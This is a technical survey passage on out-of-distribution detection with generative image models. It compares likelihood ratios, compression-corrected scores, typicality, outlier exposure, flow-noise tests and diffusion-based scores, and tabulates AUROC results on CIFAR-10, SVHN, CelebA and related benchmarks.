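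Kasieczka and colleagues tested this on two-dimensional data. The normal points came from a Gaussian with mean 0 in each direction, and the anomalies from one with mean 1. Using a flow's density, they detected the anomalies reasonably well in the original coordinates, but the method failed after a map that made the normal data uniform. After another map, tanh(x + 2), it systematically kept the anomalies and rejected normal points. They also trained a classifier to tell normal data from a mixture containing 10% anomalies, which in effect learns the ratio of their densities. The classifier performed equally well in all three encodings. They caution that the ratio may still be easier to learn in some coordinates.

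The proof that a plain density threshold is optimal assumed that outside images come from a uniform distribution, but whether a distribution is uniform depends on the encoding. If brightness x is uniform between 0 and 1, x exceeds 0.79 about 21% of the time, but if x³ is uniform, x exceeds 0.79 about half the time. For photographs, a uniform distribution over pixel values produces coloured static. Switching colour systems would only change the colours of the static, and neither version is a plausible model of house-number images.

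Choosing an encoding is the same decision as choosing an outside source. In an encoding where u is uniform with density 1, the determinant must equal u(x), so the density of normal images is exactly p(x)/u(x). *FLatS* (2023) gives an example in which normal data follow a Gaussian with mean 0 and standard deviation 1, and outliers follow one with mean 0 and standard deviation 0.1. The outliers are where normal data are densest, so a threshold on p accepts them. In an encoding that spreads the outliers evenly, the density of normal data is 0.1 at the centre and 8.6 at x = 0.3, so a threshold on density rejects the centre.

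Järve and colleagues suspect that there is always an encoding that makes outliers uniformly distributed. The Knothe–Rosenblatt rearrangement is one such encoding when the outlier distribution u has a positive density on a convex region, but building it requires knowing u. In practice, they suggest measuring density in the features of a trained classifier instead of in pixels. With CIFAR-10 as the normal data, the density of these features detected CIFAR-100 images with an AUROC of 0.869, compared with 0.55 for Glow's pixel density in Grathwohl and colleagues' test. Using classifier features is more than a change of coordinates, because the classifier also discards information and its training labels influence what it keeps.

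Andi Zhang (2022) argues in *Falsehoods that ML researchers believe about OOD detection* that the ratio should be seen as the principled method, not as a repair for density. The cancellation supports this only if the choice of u doesn't depend on the encoding. Some methods create their second dataset by replacing random pixels with uniformly distributed values. Dauncey and colleagues observe that this makes the ratio depend on the encoding again, because values drawn uniformly in RGB are not uniform in HSV.

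## Scores that replace raw density

Density alone cannot show that an image came from another source, because that depends on the ratio of p(x) to u(x), the density of that source. Most scores proposed to replace p(x) contain a guess at u(x), often an implicit one. The assumptions behind these scores are easier to compare than their published results, which are an unreliable basis for choosing between them because the same score can do very well in one paper and very badly in another.

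### Likelihood ratios

Ren and colleagues proposed the most direct replacement in *Likelihood Ratios for Out-of-Distribution Detection* (2019). They train a second, "background" model p₀ and treat an image as suspect when

log p(x) − log p₀(x)

is low. If outside images really followed p₀, no other ranking could do better. But Ren and colleagues train p₀ on normal images with some pixels randomly replaced, and few real sources produce images like that. They rely on a weaker assumption, that both models learn the same low-level statistics. These should then cancel, so that the difference mostly reflects what the image shows.

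Two 2026 studies tested older scores like this one on flows. Bomatter and colleagues used a continuous flow, and Kim and Yoon used a residual flow, which is also invertible. The table gives AUROCs with CIFAR-10 as the normal data. CelebA faces are the harder case to detect.

| Score | SVHN, Bomatter and colleagues | CelebA, Bomatter and colleagues | SVHN, Kim and Yoon | CelebA, Kim and Yoon |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
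| Raw density | 0.105 | 0.496 | 0.026 | 0.635 |
| Likelihood ratio | not tested | not tested | 0.851 | 0.702 |
| Compressed length subtracted | 0.782 | 0.615 | 0.794 | 0.625 |
| Typicality | 0.790 | 0.421 | 0.887 | 0.363 |

The ratio largely corrects the reversal on house numbers, but it can also make a working detector fail. With MNIST digits as the normal data, Kim and Yoon's flow detected clothing with an AUROC of 0.979 using raw density and 0.087 using the ratio. This can happen only if the background model places clothing even further below digits in density than the main model does. So the background model was a poor stand-in for the source of the clothing images, and dividing by its density removed the useful signal.

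### Subtracting the compressed length

Serrà and colleagues (2020), in *Input Complexity and Out-of-Distribution Detection with Likelihood-Based Generative Models*, found a strong correlation between an image's likelihood and the size of its compressed file. Lu and colleagues' later rankings point the same way. Serrà and colleagues therefore subtract the compressed size:

S(x) = b(x) − c(x)

Here b(x) is the image's bits per dimension under the model, and c(x) is the compressed file's size in bits divided by the number of colour values. An image with a high score is suspect.

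This score is also a likelihood ratio, because a lossless compressor that encodes an image in L bits behaves like a distribution that gives the image a probability of about 2^−L. The score therefore assumes that PNG, or whichever compressor one uses, is a good code for out-of-distribution images.

The average scores of the small Glow model from 2018 show how the correction works. The file sizes below are invented round numbers.

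| | CIFAR-10 photograph | House number |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Bits per dimension under Glow | 3.464 | 2.389 |
| Compressed file | 2,250 bytes | 1,500 bytes |
| Compressed bits per dimension | 5.859 | 3.906 |
| Corrected score | −2.395 | −1.517 |

The house number looks more normal than the photograph by 1.075 bits per dimension before the correction, and more suspect by 0.878 after it. The order reverses because the two files differ by 750 bytes, and any difference above 413 bytes (1.075 × 3,072 / 8) would reverse it. If the house number took 1,900 bytes, its score would be −2.559 and it would still look more normal than the photograph.

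The two studies report similar results for this correction when CIFAR-10 is the normal data, but not when the flow was trained on faces. With faces as the normal data and house numbers as the outliers, Kim and Yoon report an AUROC of 0.800. Bomatter and colleagues report 0.077, worse than the 0.179 they got from raw density. With CIFAR-10 photographs as the outliers, the figures are 0.574 and 0.224. The correction compares the flow's code with the compressor's, so changing either one can change the result greatly.

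### The typicality test

The test that Nalisnick and colleagues proposed in 2019 treats unusually high densities as suspect too. For a single image the score is

T(x) = | −log p(x) − Ĥ |

where Ĥ is the average of −log p(x) over the training images. It assumes that outside images score unusually high or unusually low, and it needs no model of where they come from.

House numbers meet this assumption under a CIFAR-10 model, but faces do not. The densities of faces are centred at about the same place as those of CIFAR-10 photographs but vary less, so the typicality test rates faces as more normal than the normal data. If both sets of scores follow bell curves with the same centre, and the outside scores are half as spread out, the AUROC is (2/π) · arctan(0.5), or 0.30. Bomatter and colleagues' result of 0.421 would correspond to outside scores about 78% as spread out as normal ones.

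Density of States Estimation (DoSE) extends the idea by checking several statistics. For a flow, these are the log-density, its Gaussian part and its volume part. DoSE fits a one-dimensional density to each statistic on normal images and adds the logs of the three fitted densities. In Bomatter and colleagues' tests, it scored 0.802 on SVHN and 0.432 on CelebA, hardly better than typicality. Both methods also ranked some of the simplest CIFAR-10 photographs among the most suspect images.

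*Out-of-Distribution Detection Methods Answer the Wrong Questions* objects that the choice of statistic is arbitrary. For example, the centre of a high-dimensional Gaussian is extremely atypical when judged by its distance from the origin, but perfectly typical when judged by the average of its coordinates.

### Likelihood regret

Xiao, Yan and Amit (2020) proposed a ratio that needs no outside data, in *Likelihood Regret*. They fine-tune the generative model, a variational autoencoder, on the one image under test and measure how much its likelihood improves:

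R(x) = log p_tuned(x) − log p(x)

A large improvement makes the image suspect, on the assumption that a trained model has little left to learn about a normal image and much more to learn about an out-of-distribution one.

If a Gaussian model has a fixed variance of 1 and fine-tuning can move only its mean μ, regret ranks images exactly as raw density does. The tuned mean lands on the image, so the regret is ½‖x − μ‖², which is a constant minus log p(x). Regret can improve on density only if the best attainable likelihood varies between images. A flexible model can reach a far higher likelihood on a plain image than on a busy one, so the term log p_tuned(x) serves the same purpose as the compressed length without requiring a compressor.

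Likelihood regret takes a lot of computation because it requires a separate optimization for every test image. The main comparisons in the 2025 and 2026 papers discussed here omit it, so it is hard to say how it would rank against newer scores.

### Training on example outliers

One can also collect examples of outside images and train on them, as Hendrycks, Mazeika and Dietterich did in 2018 under the name outlier exposure. For a classifier f with K labels, the training loss is

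L = E_in[ −log f_y(x) ] + α · E_out[ −(1/K) Σ log f_c(x) ]

The first term is ordinary training. The second, in which the sum runs over all labels c, pushes the classifier towards equal probabilities on the example outliers. If u(x) is the density of those examples, the classifier that minimizes this loss outputs

f_y(x) = ( p(x) · p(y|x) + α · u(x)/K ) / ( p(x) + α · u(x) )

This is Meinke and Hein's discounted confidence, with α in place of the prior odds. Outlier exposure therefore learns the density ratio without estimating either density, as long as future outliers resemble the outlier examples used in training.

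*Out-of-Distribution Detection Methods Answer the Wrong Questions* tests this condition in two ways. In one experiment, a ResNet-18 trained on CIFAR-10 with α = 0.5 became better at detecting images from most of six outside datasets, but not from MNIST, probably because digits look so unlike the example outliers. Its accuracy fell by more than 10% on images of familiar classes that were taken from other datasets or artificially damaged, evidently because training it to be uncertain about a broad set of images also made it uncertain about some it should have labelled.

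The other experiment used a classifier trained on keyboards and porcupines, with cups and skyscrapers as examples of a third, "outside" class. It recognized bottles and cans as outside images but did poorly on hamsters and mice, which are more like porcupines than cups.

### Densities of learned features

Measuring density in a classifier's features instead of in pixels relies on the assumption that out-of-distribution images land in sparse parts of feature space. Järve and colleagues trained a diffusion model on the features of a ResNet-18 and computed the features' likelihoods with the ODE method.

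With CIFAR-10 as the normal data, this density detected SVHN with an AUROC of 0.933 and the harder CIFAR-100 with 0.865. Using only the Gaussian part of the log-density, without the volume term, raised these to 0.939 and 0.885. A simple detector that measures the distance to the nearest training images in feature space got 0.927 and 0.897. So the reversal on SVHN disappears, but density has no clear advantage over distance.

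The method did much worse with 200 ImageNet classes as the normal data. On the harder group of outside datasets its AUROC was 0.522, close to guessing, while the best competing detector got 0.837. On the easier group the figures were 0.638 and 0.939. A single Gaussian fitted to the same features did better than the method, with 0.709 on the harder group and 0.772 on the easier one. Järve and colleagues suspect that their diffusion model was too small for 200 classes, or that they trained it badly.

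The 2025 critique, *Out-of-Distribution Detection Methods Answer the Wrong Questions*, raises the more basic problem that a density model can detect outside images better while fitting normal images worse. The paper fits a mixture of Gaussians, one per class, to the features that a ResNet-50 computes from ImageNet photographs. The outside images come from ImageNet-OOD, a set of photographs whose classes do not overlap with the normal ones. The paper then deliberately worsens the model by gradually replacing the estimated covariance with the identity matrix, which treats every direction in feature space alike. The likelihood of normal images fell, and the AUROC rose at every step.

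One plausible reason is that the fitted Gaussian divides each deviation by how much normal images vary in that direction. If outside images differ mainly along directions where normal images also vary a lot, the correct covariance scales down a difference that the identity matrix would preserve. The identity matrix isn't necessarily a good choice in general, because the paper also found that the feature directions that best reveal one outside dataset can make a detector worse on others. Choosing a covariance because it detects ImageNet-OOD is another way of choosing u(x).

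Järve and colleagues' comparison of density models comes closest to evidence for the other side. On the harder datasets for CIFAR-10, their diffusion density scored 0.873, a single Gaussian 0.692 and a mixture of Gaussians 0.629. They conclude that better density estimators are better detectors, except on ImageNet-200. Both findings can be true, because a better model of normal images may improve detection of images from some outside sources and worsen it for others.

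Features can also capture the wrong details. In an example from the 2025 critique, the normal data contain 1,000 breeds of dog and 10 breeds of cat. If dogs and cats are equally common, a typical dog breed is 100 times rarer than a typical cat breed. A model that captures the frequency of each breed perfectly will then score dogs as more anomalous than cats, which doesn't help detect airplanes.

### Noise set by similarity

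Kim and Yoon keep the density of pixels but change the image before scoring it. Noise lowers the density of house numbers, but a detector doesn't know which images are house numbers, so their method, SPEM, adds noise to every image, with standard deviation

σ = (1 − λ) · α

Here λ is the highest cosine similarity between the image's features and those of any stored training image. The features come from a network trained on ImageNet. The constant α is set to 0.4 on a pixel scale from 0 to 1. An image unlike all the training images gets more noise and therefore a lower density.

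| Normal data | Outside data | Raw density | SPEM | Similarity λ alone |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| CIFAR-10 | SVHN | 0.026 | 0.992 | 0.995 |
| CIFAR-10 | CelebA | 0.635 | 0.983 | 0.989 |
| CIFAR-100 | SVHN | 0.028 | 0.936 | 0.953 |
| FashionMNIST | MNIST | 0.880 | 0.921 | 0.945 |

SPEM's AUROCs are the highest in this section for CIFAR-10, but the last column shows that they come from plain similarity. SPEM beat plain similarity on only one of ten dataset pairs, by 0.0003. Kim and Yoon do not claim that SPEM surpasses similarity, and present the method mainly as evidence that entropy controls the ranking.

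To see whether the flow can add anything, they replaced λ with random numbers that separate normal from outside images only moderately, with an AUROC of about 0.76. SPEM then reached between 0.785 and 0.819. But SVHN was the normal data in this test, and raw density alone separates it from the three outside datasets almost perfectly, with AUROCs of at least 0.995. SPEM therefore improved on the weak similarity signal but did much worse than raw density alone.

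### Testing the noise behind an image

A continuous flow maps each image to a point z with 3,072 coordinates. For normal images, the coordinates should look like independent draws from a standard Gaussian. Signal in the Noise (SITN), by Bomatter and colleagues, tests this directly, using two statistics rather than the density.

The Anderson–Darling statistic checks whether the values, taken together, follow a bell curve:

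A = −D − Σ ((2i − 1)/D) · [ ln Φ(z₍ᵢ₎) + ln(1 − Φ(z₍D+1−i₎)) ]

where z₍₁₎ to z₍D₎ are the coordinates in ascending order and Φ is the cumulative distribution function of the standard Gaussian. The centre of the Gaussian, where every coordinate is zero, is the densest point of all, but it fails this test badly because 3,072 identical values don't form a bell curve.

The other statistic measures patterns among the coordinates of z. It is the standard deviation of z's power spectrum divided by the spectrum's mean. For independent Gaussian values this ratio should be about 1, and repeating structure such as a checkerboard raises it. SITN converts each statistic into a percentile among normal images and takes the larger of the two, so one clear irregularity is enough to produce a high score.

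| Normal data | Outside data | Raw density | SITN |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| CIFAR-10 | SVHN | 0.105 | 0.946 |
| CIFAR-10 | CelebA | 0.496 | 0.671 |
| CelebA | SVHN | 0.179 | 0.986 |
| CelebA | CIFAR-10 | 0.728 | 0.910 |
| SVHN | CIFAR-10 | 0.980 | 0.986 |

This is good evidence that the flow contains information about unfamiliar images that its density does not capture. SITN requires no outside data or second network. Unlike a density threshold, it works whether CIFAR-10 is the training set and SVHN the unfamiliar one, or the reverse.

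The theory behind SITN is weaker than its results. As a group, normal images map to Gaussian noise and images from any other source do not, but a single outside image can still map to noise that looks ordinary. Zhang, Goldstein and Ranganath's limit implies that, for any test of a single image, some outside source can produce images that pass. SITN therefore assumes that unfamiliar content leaves one of two traces. It also has a known fault with normal images, because large plain backgrounds remain visible in the noise even for CIFAR-10 photographs and make them fail the Anderson–Darling test.

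### Reconstruction error and uncertainty in diffusion models

A diffusion model can score an image without computing its likelihood. One adds noise to the image, has the model remove it, and measures how far the result is from the original. The model is expected to reconstruct familiar images better.

Javid, Shoushtari and González-Prelcic (2026), in *DUO*, show that this can fail even with a perfect denoiser. The average error on outside images minus the average error on normal ones equals

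(difference in how hard the images are to denoise) + (mismatch between the two distributions)

The mismatch is never negative, but the total can be negative if outside images are easy enough to denoise. The entropy identity has the same structure, since low entropy can outweigh the divergence.

For example, suppose that in one dimension the standard deviation is 1 for normal data, 0.5 for outside data and 1 for the added noise, and all means are zero. The best denoiser for normal data halves the noisy value. Its average squared error is 0.50 on normal data and 0.31 on outside data. The outside data are easier to denoise, which lowers the error by 0.30, and using a denoiser meant for normal data adds back only 0.11.

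Shoushtari, Wang and colleagues (2025), in *EigenScore*, use the model's uncertainty instead. Many clean images could have produced the same noisy one, and the covariance of these candidates measures how much they differ. At noise level σ_t, it equals

Σ_t = σ_t² · ∇D(x_t)

where D is the denoiser and ∇D its Jacobian. EigenScore adds up the few largest eigenvalues of Σ_t, standardizes the sum at several noise levels, and adds the results. It assumes that the model is more uncertain about outside images.

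To support this assumption, the paper proves that on outside images, a denoiser trained on normal data does at least as badly as one trained on those outside images. It then concludes that the first denoiser does worse on outside images than on normal ones. That does not follow, as the one-dimensional example shows. The covariance there is 0.5 for every input, so EigenScore could do no better than chance.

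The covariance can help when normal data form separate groups. Javid and colleagues consider normal data on two parallel sheets and outside data on the plane halfway between them. Under heavy noise, a noisy point could have come from either sheet, so the denoiser predicts the midpoint. Outside points then have a smaller reconstruction error than normal points but a larger covariance, because their noisy versions are more ambiguous between the sheets.

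DUO combines reconstruction error with a related measure of sensitivity. It nudges the noisy image in 32 random directions and records how an intermediate layer of the network responds. The sensitivity score is the sum of the three largest eigenvalues of the covariance of these responses. After standardizing both scores on normal images, DUO computes

S(x) = γ · (reconstruction score) + (1 − γ) · (sensitivity score)

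The method sets the weight γ using only normal images. It picks the layer that best separates normal images from their rotated and flipped copies. This assumes that a layer that reacts to an upside-down truck will also react to an unfamiliar object.

The table shows Javid and colleagues' results with CIFAR-10 as the normal data, and the average over 12 pairs of datasets.

| Score | SVHN | CIFAR-100 | CelebA | Average of 12 pairs |
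| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Diffusion likelihood | 0.545 | 0.558 | 0.599 | 0.584 |
| Reconstruction error (DDPM-OOD) | 0.944 | 0.618 | 0.642 | 0.817 |
| EigenScore | 0.810 | 0.880 | 0.873 | 0.838 |
| DUO | 0.986 | 0.876 | 0.872 | 0.897 |

DUO performs well on house numbers, as reconstruction error does, and on CIFAR-100, as EigenScore does. It takes 0.28 seconds per image, compared with 9.48 for EigenScore. It remains weak when CIFAR-100 is the normal data, scoring 0.657 against CIFAR-10 and 0.544 against faces.

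Shoushtari and colleagues' own figures for EigenScore are somewhat higher, averaging 0.869, but they tuned the number of noise levels on validation data. With one fixed setting, the average was 0.834. Going from 5 noise levels to 10 lowered the result on house numbers from 0.778 to 0.627.

Another recent score uses the size of the model's noise predictions ε_t and how quickly they change between noise levels:

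f₁ = Σ ‖ε_t‖²

f₂ = Σ ‖ε_{t+1} − ε_t‖²

In *Geometry over Density*, Li, Qin and colleagues (2026) compare these two numbers with those of about 100 normal images. Their method needs no retraining when the normal data change. They report 0.951 on house numbers but 0.547 on CIFAR-100. Two numbers that summarize the whole image probably cannot separate sets of photographs that differ only in their subjects.

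Their paper also shows that comparisons between papers are unreliable. It lists DDPM-OOD at 0.085 for CIFAR-10 against SVHN, while Javid and colleagues list 0.944. For diffusion likelihood on the same pair, the two papers give 0.046 and 0.545. Differences this large must come from how each group implemented the method, and they are bigger than most improvements new papers report.

*Out-of-Distribution Detection Methods Answer the Wrong Questions* also criticizes the use of diffusion models, based on tests of a Diffusion Transformer trained on ImageNet at 256 by 256 pixels. The model's training loss, which approximates a bound on the likelihood, detected plant and animal photographs from iNaturalist reasonably well but failed badly on Describable Textures, which contains close-ups of patterned surfaces. Although the model had never trained on that dataset, it often reconstructed the textures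 accurately after noise was added, so its loss on them was low.

With ImageNet at 64 by 64 pixels as the normal data, and house numbers and textures as the outside data, DUO averaged 0.882 and EigenScore 0.732. The failure on textures therefore seems to come more from using the loss as a score than from diffusion models in general, though the image size was different and the average includes house numbers, which are easier. The paper's main objection still stands, because neither score estimates how likely an image is under any other source.

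### From foreign photographs to contrived images

Almost all the evidence for these scores comes from tests on ordinary images from other datasets. The main experiments on SITN, SPEM, EigenScore, DUO and feature densities include no fooling images or photographs perturbed to mislead a classifier. The paper that introduced outlier exposure did test synthetic noise and blobs, which are unrecognizable but not optimized against a classifier. Raw density has therefore been studied more on contrived images, and the attacks by Uesato and colleagues defeated it.

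The nearest substitute is Bomatter and colleagues' test on artificially damaged CIFAR-10 photographs. SITN averaged 0.85 over the 19 kinds of damage, compared with 0.59 for raw density, 0.69 for typicality and 0.78 for DoSE. It did much better than raw density on Gaussian blur (0.75 against 0.20) and JPEG artefacts (0.97 against 0.45). But SITN, which corrects the reversal on house numbers, did worse than raw density on Gaussian noise (0.91 against 1.00), the kind of damage that most resembles an ordinary adversarial perturbation.

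Subtracting the compressed length could have the same drawback, but more severely. Noise raises an image's bits per dimension, which is how density detects it, but it also makes the PNG file longer. If both rise by the same amount, the corrected score stays the same and fails to detect the perturbation.

The correction should help with very regular fooling images, such as the uniform grey image that scored 0.589 bits per dimension under Glow. With the invented file sizes above, that image would match a photograph's corrected score only if its compressed file took about 1,150 bytes, and a single-colour image of this size compresses to far less.
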